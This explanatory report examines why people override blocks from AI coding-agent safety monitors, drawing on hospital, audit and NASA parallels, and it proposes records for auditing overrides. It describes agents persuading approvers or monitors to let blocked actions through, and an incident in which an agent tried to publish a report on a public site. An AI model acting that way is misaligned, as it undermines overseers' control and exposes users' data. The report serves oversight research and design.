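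Current models can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. AI was also roughly three times as effective at getting people to donate real money. Part of its approach was to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, and a good explanation of a blocked action would also give concrete facts about what the action would achieve.

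But persuading someone about politics or a donation differs from getting them to approve an action. Moody reports in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* that participants spent an average of 14 minutes in conversation, while people in Yan's experiment on permission rules spent about nine seconds on each prompt. A developer can also check many of an agent's statements against the code. Still, the agent may not need much persuasive skill, because a developer who wants the task finished already has a reason to say yes.

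As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published field data on how often agents persuade people to lift blocks. The studies above show that agents can mislead, that people often fail to notice, and that models can be very persuasive in long conversations, but none measures how many harmful overrides result. To find out, researchers could show approvers the same blocks with and without the agent's explanation, and compare how many correct and mistaken blocks they override in each case.

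### Keeping the agent's prose from the monitor

One defence is to have the monitor judge an action without reading the agent's justification for it, as Claude Code's classifier does. Kodathala and colleagues cite research in which agents' justifications made automated monitors more likely to approve actions that broke policy.

Anthropic compared several versions of its classifier and found that it performed worse on overeager actions when it was shown the agent's messages and the output of the agent's commands. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier for the classifier to follow and gives the agent fewer chances to influence the verdict by how it presents the action. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well as the agent's messages and command output, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

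The main drawback is more mistaken blocks, because the monitor loses true information along with the persuasion. The defence also protects only the monitor. After a block, the agent can still argue for the action to the user, who sees its explanation in full.

Withholding the prose would also change the override record, because when an agent persuades the monitor, the monitor doesn't block the action and there is nothing to override. Suppose the agent's arguments raised the original monitor's miss rate in the earlier illustration from 17 to 40 per cent. Four of the ten harmful actions would then run without a block, instead of about two. Yet the careful approver's override rate would rise only from 80 to 83 per cent, so an auditor watching that rate would probably see nothing wrong.

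If the monitor did not see the agent's prose, it would block more of those harmful actions. Any argument the agent made for them would then go to a person and could be recorded in the log. The monitor would also lack facts that could have prevented some mistaken blocks, so approvers would probably override more of these. A higher override rate after such a change would therefore not necessarily mean that approvers had become less careful.

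### An approval screen the agent cannot write

One way to protect the approver is to have trusted software describe the action. In the system that Kodathala and colleagues built, the agent sends its proposed action to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control. The gateway converts the action into a standard description that includes every recipient, file and amount, and builds the approval screen from it. The user approves on their phone, which creates a digital signature for that exact description. The gateway then runs the action it stored, so the agent can't swap in a different one after approval.

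In the example of the email to the boss, the screen's title lists both recipients, including the hidden one. The agent's explanation is in a separate, collapsed box labelled as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the screen on 15 AI models acting as approvers. The models refused 30 per cent of harmful requests when they read only the agent's description, and 98 per cent when they had the trusted screen. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from zero to 16 per cent. Most of these occurred because the test used placeholder text instead of real messages, and the models objected to sending it. Without the placeholder cases, the rate would have been about 2 per cent.

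People might not do as well. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw an accurate account of an action's consequences still approved 24 per cent of malicious requests. The screen also doesn't help an approver who ignores it and trusts the agent. In a simulation of such an approver, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded whether the approver was shown the agent's description alone or the trusted screen. When the researchers removed the agent's explanation from the screen, the figure fell to 5 per cent. But removing explanations would also remove the honest ones that help people correct mistaken blocks. Hiding the explanation until the approver has read the action seems a reasonable compromise, though nobody appears to have tested it on people.

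The screen works best for actions with clear parts, such as an email or a payment. For a coding agent, it could accurately display `python3 setup.py` without showing what the script would do. Someone also has to define the parts of each tool's actions in advance, which is more work for a coding agent that can run almost any command.

If people read the screen, they should make fewer harmful overrides, though the overall override rate might barely change when most blocks are mistaken. Cautious approvers might also override fewer mistaken blocks, because a more detailed screen gives them more to object to.

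The larger benefit would be a more reliable record. In four of the eight cases where Kodathala and colleagues could test it, other software could change an action after a person had approved it. A log from one of those systems might therefore show approval for a different action from the one that ran. With a signature, an auditor could check that the approved action was the one that ran. If installations in the Cincinnati case had required this kind of approval, "continué" would not have been enough, and the record would have shown an unsigned request. A signature still can't show whether the person read the screen before approving.

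## How do workplaces push people to override?

A developer who overrides a block may be thinking less about the agent's explanation than about a release due that afternoon or a manager waiting for the result. Even an alert, well-informed approver can make harmful overrides if the workplace rewards overriding.

### Who pays for delay and who pays for damage

Suppose a developer faces a block with a 17 per cent chance of being correct, as under the original monitor in the earlier illustration. Overriding a correct block would cause damage costing the company $10,000. The expected cost of overriding is therefore $1,700, so the company is better off leaving the block in place unless the delay would cost more.

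Suppose the delay would cost $500, and the developer would bear all of it by working late. They would bear only a tenth of any damage, through blame or repair work. The developer then compares $500 with $170, so an override makes sense for them even though it is a bad bet for the company. A tight deadline widens the gap by making the delay more costly to the developer.

These figures are invented, and few people would do the calculation. A company could also discourage its developers from overriding mistaken blocks if it punishes harmful overrides but ignores lost time.

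### Delivery pressure among developers

*Let the Agent Do It?* is based on interviews held between June and August 2026 with 18 software practitioners, half of them working in Sweden. The interviews usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered how people understood their agents and handled permission requests. A survey of 115 practitioners was then used to see whether the same themes came up more widely, and 107 of them answered the questions about permissions.

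One interviewee, describing having three hours to deliver something, said, "I'm not going to read anything." They would test the result afterwards and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish. A third said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

In the survey, 42 per cent said they sometimes cut back or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The question combined all three causes, so it's unclear how many people were rushed rather than tired. A third had become less careful about permission requests over time. But 31 per cent said they took more care at work than on personal projects.

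The study relied on self-reports from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views. It also covered permission prompts, not overrides of blocks.

High stakes don't guarantee careful approval. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure might injure someone or disrupt operations. For six of the seven kinds of action, this group reported skipping close review more often than the other developers did. The survey doesn't show that pressure was the cause, as these developers may have relied on later testing or been more candid about their habits.

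### Nurses at the medicine cabinet

Hospitals have studied how workplace pressure affects a different kind of override. Many wards keep drugs in an automated dispensing cabinet, a computerised store that normally releases a drug only after a pharmacist has checked the prescription. A nurse can override this requirement and take the drug before the check, which may be essential in an emergency.

*Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* (Jung, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 papers on these cabinets. Several of the reasons it reports for overriding have little to do with a nurse's judgment of the drug. Queues at the cabinet encouraged workarounds. Written procedures conflicted, and staff were unsure which overrides the rules allowed. Late prescriptions also led to overrides, because a pharmacist can't check an order that nobody has entered. Among the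 most common requests from nurses surveyed in Qatar was for the pharmacy to enter prescriptions faster.

One study in the review tried to measure how many overrides in an emergency department were unnecessary by comparing when each patient received a drug with when a pharmacist finished checking the order. For about 27 per cent of the overridden drugs, the check had finished by the time the patient received the drug, so the override had saved no time. AHRQ PSNet's *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (2022) summarises the same study as finding that overrides were frequently not for emergencies.

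The 27 per cent figure is useful, but it depends on hindsight. A nurse who overrides doesn't know whether the pharmacist will finish in five minutes or thirty. Some of the other 73 per cent may also have been unnecessary, because giving a drug before the check finishes doesn't prove that the patient needed it urgently.

People sometimes reveal the pressure they were under in the reason they give for an override. Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Establishing and Managing an ADM Override Compliance System* quotes a reason a user typed into a medication dispensing cabinet: "Sent to pharmacy. I'm about to go home." Staff reviewed other typed reasons by hand and found some valid.

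Skipping the check can have severe consequences. Jung and colleagues mention a well-known accident in which someone used an override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses muscles, instead of the sedative Versed.

A cabinet holds back a drug because a check is unfinished, not because anyone has objected to it. The closest equivalent for a coding agent is a block caused by a monitor timeout. Developers who use agents could easily face conflicting procedures too. If a company's release checklist requires a command that its monitor always blocks, a developer has to break one rule or the other. Repeated overrides of that block would mostly show that nobody had reconciled the two rules.

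Changing the rules can also change compliance figures without changing what people do. Jung and colleagues describe a policy update that raised the number of drugs approved for override from 80 to 106. The update may have been sensible, but nurses' overrides of the newly approved drugs would then count as compliant.

### Who sets the alerts and who receives them

The people who decide what to block often don't deal with the interruptions themselves. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital about alerts that interrupt clinicians. Fifteen were clinicians who received the alerts, and the other seven helped approve, design or maintain them.

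The clinicians would tolerate false alarms about critical dangers but wanted fewer for lesser ones. People on the governance side said safety leaders generally preferred sensitive alerts. One said the balance was "heavy toward over alerting is better than under alerting". Another described a fear that without an alert someone would miss a problem, leading to a safety incident or a citation from the hospital's accreditor, and said there was some distrust that clinicians would do the right thing.

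The two groups also defined success differently. Clinicians cared whether an alert changed a patient's treatment, while the hospital's information systems administration counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed. A member of the systems team thought that even 20 per cent acceptance would make an alert "really good", a standard an alert could meet while clinicians dismissed it four times in five.

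Unpopular alerts were hard to remove because the systems team usually had to persuade the committee that had asked for them. The hospital had thousands of alerts and retired zero to two a month, so retiring 1,000 would take more than 40 years.

This was a small study at one hospital. Only four of about 444 clinicians agreed to take part after the first email, and the other 11 came through colleagues' suggestions, so the sample may lean towards people with strong opinions. The clinicians thought critical dangers such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, justified false alarms, yet they rarely found the hospital's sepsis alerts useful.

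A company could easily recreate this arrangement with coding agents. Its security team would answer for any harmful action the monitor missed, while its developers would lose time to mistaken blocks. A high override rate might then depend more on how the security team configured the monitor than on how careful the developers were.

### When the instruction comes from above

An approver may also override a block because a senior person told them to. That person may know something relevant, such as that the database is only a test copy. Or they may just want the work finished tonight, which has no bearing on whether the block is correct. Either way, the log would probably name only the developer who approved the action.

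Financial auditors have long worried about "management override of controls", in which managers get around safeguards that otherwise appear to work, for instance by entering false figures in the accounts or telling an employee to do so. *AS 2401*, a US standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, lists three conditions usually present in fraud: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way to rationalise the act. It adds that even otherwise honest people can commit fraud under enough pressure.

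*ISA 240 (Revised)* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2025) requires auditors to treat management override of controls as a fraud risk, whatever their own assessment of the company. The reasoning is that managers can override controls in unpredictable ways and that the risk exists in every organisation, though its level varies. The revised standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

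Auditors have to test entries in the accounts, especially those made at the end of a reporting period. They also check accounting estimates for bias and ask whether unusual transactions have a genuine business purpose. The PCAOB's *AS 2110* also requires them to ask a company's internal auditors about any overrides they know of and the circumstances.

The comparison with coding agents is limited because fraud is deliberate and usually hidden, whereas a developer who overrides a soft block is using a permitted feature that may leave a record. Treating every override as suspected fraud would be unfair and would probably push people towards bypasses. The standing review is the part worth copying, because it doesn't depend on somebody first noticing a high override rate.

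A manager who can loosen the monitor's rules can prevent a block instead of overriding it. This is the closest equivalent to management override, and it may not appear among the overrides. An auditor would also need to examine rule changes, particularly those made shortly before a deadline.

### When exceptions become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from safety norms. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through rubber O-ring seals in one of its boosters.

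Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan expected to find managers who had broken the rules under production pressure, but the records showed that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and followed it consistently. Engineers examined the O-rings after flights and tried to fix the problems they found. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. According to Flight Safety Australia (2017), each flight without a bad outcome reinforced the belief that it was safe to continue. Each review also used the previous decision as its standard, so the limit of what was acceptable moved a little at a time.

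Before Challenger's final launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, says the book mainly argues against the idea that NASA managers knowingly overrode the engineers' objections to protect the schedule. Vaughan still thinks pressure mattered, but as part of how a whole organisation came to see the risk as normal.

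A developer who has overridden the same kind of block 20 times without trouble will naturally expect the next override to be safe. But if each override had a 3 per cent chance of causing damage, 20 in a row would cause none 54 per cent of the time. Some damage, such as the misuse of a leaked password, also takes months to surface.

The comparison with NASA is weaker in other ways. NASA had physical evidence of a problem, because O-rings came back damaged from flights that had otherwise gone well. A developer who overrides a mistaken block may see no sign of danger because the action was safe. If most blocks are mistaken, it is reasonable to learn to expect false alarms, and calling that habit "deviance" assumes that the blocks were correct.

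NASA's decisions were also formal and collective, while a developer may override a block alone in seconds. A better parallel is a team that overrides a block many times, adds a permanent exception because nothing went wrong, and then uses that exception to justify a broader one. Vaughan's idea fits that team well if it had evidence of danger along the way, such as a deletion it barely managed to reverse.

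### Telling pressure from sound judgment

Pressure can be a good reason to override a block. Suppose an online shop has stopped taking payments, and a monitor blocks the command that would restart the service. In one test described earlier, only one of 14 blocks on restarts was correct. If a wrongly approved restart would cost $10,000, the expected cost of overriding such a block is about $700. An outage that costs $5,000 an hour justifies the override, unless the approver has a specific reason to think the block is correct. Jung and colleagues also regard cabinet overrides as necessary to prevent delays, and want hospitals to define when staff may use them.

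A rise in the override rate before a deadline may mean that people are being careless, or that they are correcting more of the monitor's mistakes. In the earlier illustration, the careful approver overrides 80 per cent of the original monitor's blocks. A deadline might lead them to override every mistaken block instead of leaving a few in place, while still overriding only 5 per cent of correct ones. Or it might lead them to override 30 per cent of correct blocks. Either change would raise the override rate to about 84 per cent, but the second would produce six times as many harmful overrides.

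To tell whether a rise in overrides before a deadline is harmful, reviewers would have to judge whether each block was correct, ideally without knowing which blocks came before the deadline. If only overrides of mistaken blocks increased, the deadline probably did little harm. An increase in overrides of correct blocks would suggest pressure, especially if the approvers had no new information about the actions.

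The kind of action also matters, because someone weighing the consequences should be more willing to override when delay is harmful and the damage from the action would be easy to undo. If a deadline leads people to approve permanent deletions as readily as changes they can reverse in a minute, they have probably stopped giving the consequences much thought. It would also help to know whether waiting was a real option, as in the emergency department study, and whether the approver checked the result after the rush.

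Teams with tight deadlines may also do riskier work, so comparing them with other teams could mislead. A better test would be to follow one team whose deadline was extended for an unrelated reason, such as a customer postponing a launch. If the work stayed the same and the team stopped overriding correct blocks once it had more time, deadline pressure would be the most likely explanation.

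## What happens when overriding is made harder or impossible?

A company whose developers override too readily can require them to type a reason or contact another person, or it can remove the option to override. Hospitals have tried all three, and two randomised trials suggest that the effect depends greatly on the kind of obstacle.

### A click, with or without a reason

A warning that people can dismiss may change very little. *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing* describes an academic medical centre where a prompt warned doctors about duplicate laboratory test orders. They overrode it more than 95 per cent of the time between May and September 2009, and in October the hospital began cancelling duplicates automatically.

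Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group based in Ohio, did better at first with a similar warning in its regional hospitals. The warning appeared 14,020 times in 2013, and doctors dropped the duplicate order 40.1 per cent of the time (Procop, 2014, *Strategies for Appropriate Test Utilization*). Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* reports that doctors have since dismissed a growing share of the warnings, and that they dropped about 15 per cent of the duplicate orders in 2024. The 2024 figures imply roughly 134,000 warnings that year, more than nine times as many as in 2013. Overload could explain the decline, though the clinic may also have extended the warning to tests that doctors more often had good reason to repeat.

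Requiring doctors to give a reason for an override ought to help, since they have to stop and think of one. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, using orders for the blood thinner warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers, a combination that can cause bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to a commercial alert that needed no response or a customised one that did. According to the trial's registry entry, MedPath's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, clinicians had to enter a specific "reason for override", and the researchers expected this to reduce such prescriptions significantly.

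The customised alert did not prevent more overrides than the passive one. Clinicians dropped the order after 25 per cent of the 464 customised alerts and 28 per cent of the 560 passive ones. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22 per cent higher with the customised alert, but the plausible range runs from 31 per cent lower to more than double, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. A typed reason may still be useful to someone reading the record later, even if it doesn't prevent the override.

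### A nearly hard stop

The same research group tested a much firmer intervention for warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, another combination that causes bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, the "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians in the control group received the usual intervention from a pharmacist.

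The trial began in August 2006 and randomised 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The desired response followed 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) with the nearly hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) in the control group.

The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that using a control group would be unethical. After six months the board ended the trial early because four patients in the nearly hard stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none came to harm, but PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) reports that the warning was abandoned.

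Four of the 194 alerts, about one in 50, were followed by a delay. Whether that was too many depends on how many bleeds the alert prevented, which can't be determined by counting what clinicians did in the next ten minutes. The 83 alerts after which clinicians reordered the drug weren't necessarily failures. About 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for a good reason, such as HIV.

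Requiring a typed reason had no measurable effect compared with its control group, while the nearly hard stop quadrupled the share of desired responses compared with its own. The two trials don't directly compare these designs because they used different drug pairs, and clinicians may have taken the antibiotic interaction more seriously.

### A phone call to the laboratory

Cleveland Clinic introduced what it calls a hard stop at its main campus in January 2011. The computer blocked doctors from ordering certain tests twice in one day, but they could still phone the laboratory to request the duplicate. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, report that doctors in an early study of the scheme overrode 3 per cent of the alerts by phoning. In 2024 they overrode 107 of 14,952 alerts, or 0.7 per cent.

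*Reducing duplicate testing* (2015) compared the clinic's two approaches and found that the hard stop prevented 92.3 per cent of duplicates, against 42.6 per cent for the warning that doctors could click away. The comparison was not randomised, and the clinic used the milder warning in its regional hospitals partly because they had a different mix of doctors. But the gap is so large that the phone call probably accounts for much of it.

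Procop describes staff who answered the phone and recorded the doctor's name, department and reason, apparently without having to judge the request. The obstacle was that doctors had to take the time to call and put their names to the request. The clinic's rules for complex genetic tests are closer to true approval by a second person. A doctor who didn't routinely treat the relevant patients needed approval from a specialist or from the laboratory, where a genetics counsellor and a pathologist reviewed the request.

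The clinic also chose its blocks carefully. It started with a dozen tests that it thought were never needed more than once a day, asked the whole medical staff to comment, and left out any test that people disagreed about. Most blocks were therefore probably correct, and a mistaken one usually led to a phone call. Procop reports no patient safety problems in the first year. Horng and colleagues point out that the reported savings don't include the time doctors spent on the phone.

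### What an agent's user cannot override

In Claude Code and Codex, users can override some blocks but not others. Claude Code's built-in hard block covers data exfiltration. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, an organisation can add other hard blocks, such as a ban on sending code to outside review services.

Codex's default policy always denies actions that the reviewer rates as critical risk, and allows high-risk actions only if the user has sufficiently authorised them (*Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, 2026).

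Anthropic groups exfiltration with mass deletion as a cause of irreversible loss, but no backup can undo a leak, and the data may belong to customers or an employer. An attacker who hijacks an agent often wants it to send data out. If a user's approval were enough to allow this, the attacker would only need to get a person to approve one misleading request, which the experiments with human approvers suggest is not very hard.

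An ordinary failure can lead to the same result. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, but a user in a hurry might well have agreed to "share it there instead".

The rule will also stop some harmless sharing. In Anthropic's example, an agent tries to post a script on a public site to get help with debugging, though the user may consider the contents confidential. The user could quickly say whether they do, but a hard rule would block the post either way.

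According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, no allow rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home directory or the root of the disk, but a person can approve it at a prompt. In auto mode, Claude Code denies the command if nobody answers the terminal prompt within two minutes. Leaving the decision to a person seems sensible, since whoever approves the deletion of a home directory is usually the one who would lose the files.

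Users can remove some hard blocks by changing their settings. A user who writes their own `hard_deny` list without the marker for the default rules removes the built-in exfiltration rule, but entries that an organisation sets centrally stay in place.

### Where the overrides go

People who can't easily override a block often find another way around it. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a Yale review of 32 articles on hospital hard stops. Hard stops outperformed soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them, but none of the studies compared how many patients came to harm. In one study, clinicians avoided a note template because it contained a hard stop. In another, the researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered one.

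Coding agents make this kind of avoidance easy. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, when Claude Code still asked for manual approval by default, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules were very broad. Five per cent of users had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43 per cent had one allowing a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. About 48 per cent of active users had a very broad rule if the percentages cover all active users, and about 24 per cent did if they cover only those who had written a rule.

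62 per cent of users had either used the mode that turns permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 25 per cent of interactive sessions that started with the checks off is more worrying, because the 62 per cent includes people who only silenced the prompt for running tests.

Trębacz and colleagues blame friction for similar behaviour inside OpenAI, including the blanket "python" rules mentioned earlier. One user's settings always allowed a command that launches another Codex agent with its checks off.

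None of this proves that hard blocks drive people to bypass checks. The figures describe people's responses to approval prompts, most of them for harmless actions, and some users who turned the checks off may have been working in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers that acceptable. But the payroll company Gusto said it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

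Users also keep getting more ways to turn off checks. Claude Code normally asks before deleting a home directory even when permission checks are off, but users can now disable that prompt with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic says to use it only in an isolated environment whose contents the user can do without.

These bypasses aren't logged as overrides, so a company could make its blocks harder to override and see its override rate fall to zero while the same commands still run on its machines.

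If developers respond to hard blocks by turning the monitor off, the harm from unmonitored work can cancel the benefit. Suppose a company makes every block hard, and its developers then do a share s of their work with the monitor off. Suppose also that this work is as risky as the rest. With soft blocks, the harmful actions that run are those the monitor misses plus a share h of those it catches, where h is the chance that an approver overrides a correct block. With hard blocks, they are the misses plus a share s of those the monitor would have caught. The change therefore reduces harm only while s is smaller than h.

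For the careful approver in the earlier illustration, h is 5 per cent, so a hard block would leave the company worse off if it moved more than 5 per cent of the work off the monitor. For the habitual approver, h is 85 per cent, so a hard block would help even if most of the work moved.

### What a hard block hides

A hard block prevents harmful overrides, but it also removes the evidence that a block was mistaken. In the illustration, the original monitor blocks about 48 of every 10,000 actions, 40 of them mistakenly. With soft blocks, a careful approver would override 38 of those 40, and someone would probably notice. With hard blocks, the log would contain 48 blocks and no overrides, just as it would if every block were correct.

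Cleveland Clinic's figures show how easily people can misread such a log. The clinic counts all 14,845 orders that stayed blocked in 2024 as unnecessary tests prevented. Most of the tests probably were unnecessary, given how the clinic chose them, but some doctors may have wanted the test and decided it wasn't worth a call. The phone line preserves some evidence, and Procop found the reasons doctors gave "educational and provocative". But the calls give only a minimum for the number of blocks doctors thought were mistaken, and the doctors who call may be the most stubborn as well as those with the best reasons.

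A company can keep a little more of this evidence by letting people object to a hard block while the action stays blocked. For example, Claude Code users can report mistaken blocks with the `/feedback` command. But reporting takes effort and doesn't unblock the action, so a low number of reports wouldn't mean that the blocks were correct. In the Philadelphia trial, researchers found the four delays by looking at what happened to the patients. In a record of clinicians' responses alone, a harmful delay would have counted as a desired response.

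### Which option fits which block

Leaving bypasses aside, a hard block is better than a soft one when the harmful overrides it prevents would cost more than the useful ones:

P·h·D > (1 − P)·b·C

P is block precision, and b is the chance that an approver overrides a mistaken block. D is the cost of the damage from a harmful action, and C is the cost of leaving a mistaken block in place, which is mostly delay. For the approvers and monitors in the illustration, the damage would have to cost at least this many times as much as the delay:

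| Illustrative figures | Original monitor (P = 17%) | Improved monitor (P = 62%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Careful approver | 92 | 11 |
| Habitual approver | 5.5 | 0.7 |

In the earlier deadline example, damage cost $10,000 and delay cost $500, a ratio of 20. At that ratio, a soft block would be better for the careful approver under the original monitor, and a hard block would be better in the other three cases. A company would need to make this comparison separately for each kind of action, because precision and damage vary so much between them.

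A click is enough to override a block when blocks are often mistaken, the action is easy to undo, or delay would cause problems. This is often true of restarting a failed service. Carpenter describes a hospital team that used similar reasoning when it chose a soft stop for certain blood-test orders, because doctors sometimes had good reasons to place them. Requiring a reason for the override adds little work, but the warfarin trial does not support relying on it to prevent harm.

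Requiring a second approver makes more sense when the damage would be permanent but legitimate exceptions exist, as with deleting old customer records from a production database. The approver has to be available quickly and know enough to judge the request. The requirement doesn't necessarily suppress good overrides, as experience at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County showed.

Hard blocks suit actions that are irreversible, are almost never legitimate, and can be delayed with little harm. In an article by Rice, Dr Jackups gives the example of a drug dose that would kill any patient. He says that hard stops should be extremely rare and that hospitals should try milder measures first. Trying milder measures first is also good advice for most agent actions, because a period with soft blocks shows how often the monitor is wrong. For sending secrets to strangers, even one harmful override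 may be unacceptable, so it makes sense to start with a hard block and look for its mistakes in some other way.

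## Which patterns in the records tell the causes apart?

A trial period with soft blocks can show how often a monitor is wrong, but only if someone can later work out why people overrode it. A log entry such as "block overridden, 16:42, user 118" doesn't help much. A fuller record can narrow down the possible causes, although almost every suspicious pattern also has an innocent explanation.

### What to record about each override

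| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact action, with its target and options | Whether the approved action is the one that ran |
| The rule that fired, or the monitor's version and settings | Whether a change to the monitor explains a change in overrides |
| The stated reason for the block | Whether the monitor objected or merely timed out |
| The screen the approver saw | Whether the approver could have spotted the problem |
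| The agent's own justification, if any | Whether the agent gave a true fact or a misleading account |
| Earlier denials of the same goal | Whether the agent kept asking |
| Time from prompt to decision | Whether the approver had time to read it |
| The approver and their role | Whether one person has a habit or a special duty |
| The approver's reason | What the monitor may have lacked |
| What happened afterwards | Whether damage followed, or someone reversed the action |

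Software can log every denial, but someone has to decide whether two different commands served the same goal. A long decision time may mean that the reviewer read carefully or was away from the screen. An auditor also needs these details for blocks that people left in place, in order to calculate override rates and compare them between rules or people.

Codex records much of this. According to OpenAI, it stores transcripts of Auto-review sessions in a folder on the user's machine by default, and users can ask Codex to analyse them before changing its policy or permissions. The documentation doesn't describe any step where a user explains an approval. Users can also write their own policy for the reviewer in a local settings file, unless their organisation has set one. An auditor would therefore have to collect each developer's transcripts and the policy that applied at the time.

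Users of Claude Code can give overrides as ordinary messages, so an auditor would have to search the conversations to find them. The "Recently denied" list also omits some blocks.

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises companies to log who made each decision, why and when. Those details show who was responsible, but they would rarely show whether a bad rule or a tired approver led to the override. AWS also recommends that each approval request describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run. Saving a copy of that request with the decision would supply most of the missing information, but not the monitor's version.

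### Patterns and their possible causes

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (Xie, Liu and He, 2026) warns against treating an override as a sign of fatigue and recommends looking at response times, reasons, safety outcomes and differences between job roles. Newton and colleagues give the same warning about fatigue.

The table below applies that approach to agents. Its rows are hypotheses that nobody appears to have validated on records from coding agents.

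| Pattern | Likely cause | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule accounts for most overrides | A bad rule | The rule guards a risky action that users often need | Judge a sample of its blocks, including those left in place |
| One person overrides far more than others | Habit | That person handles releases or emergencies | Compare people on the same kind of block |
| Overrides rise late in sessions | Fatigue | Risky but intended steps, such as deployment, come last | Compare the same kind of action early and late |
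| Overrides follow the agent's justification | Persuasion | The agent supplied a true fact that the monitor lacked | Check that fact against other records |
| Overrides follow repeated denials | The agent wore the approver down | The agent switched to a safer version of the action | Compare the first and last actions |
| Overrides rise near deadlines | Pressure | Release work triggers more mistaken blocks | Judge the blocks without knowing their dates |
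| One team overrides far more than others | Pressure from a manager | The team uses a server that the monitor doesn't recognise | Add the server to the trusted list and see whether the blocks stop |
| Overrides jump on one date | A new monitor version | The work itself changed | Check the monitor's change log, then ask the team |
| Decisions take a second or two | Nobody is reading | The approver knows this block well | See whether the same person slows down for unfamiliar blocks |

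Comparing people on the same kind of block can change the conclusion. Suppose two developers each override 90 per cent of blocks on service restarts and 30 per cent of blocks on deletions. One gets 80 restart blocks and 20 deletion blocks, while the other gets 20 and 80. Their overall override rates are 78 and 42 per cent, even though they override each kind of block at the same rate.

People work longer sessions before a deadline, so pressure and fatigue may both produce overrides late in the evening. Fatigue is the better explanation if overrides rise late in long sessions even in quiet weeks, while pressure is more likely if they rise from the first hour of the day in the week before a release.

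Another problem is that few blocks reach a person, so patterns can appear by chance. An auditor who tested for nine independent patterns, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, would have a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one that wasn't there. Looking for a pattern in one month's records and then checking whether it recurs in the next would be safer.

### Eleven alerts at the Mayo Clinic

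*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar analysis of records from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, for January to June 2023. It covered about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted staff, excluding warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

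The 11 alerts produced so many overrides more because staff saw them often than because they were bad alerts. Staff overrode them about 95 per cent of the time and the rest about 75 per cent of the time. If the 11 produced half of the overrides, these rates imply that they made up about 44 per cent of the alerts staff saw. A company that ranks its monitor's rules by number of overrides will likewise find the rules that fire most often at the top. Starting with those is a sensible way to save people time, but the worst rule may be much further down the list.

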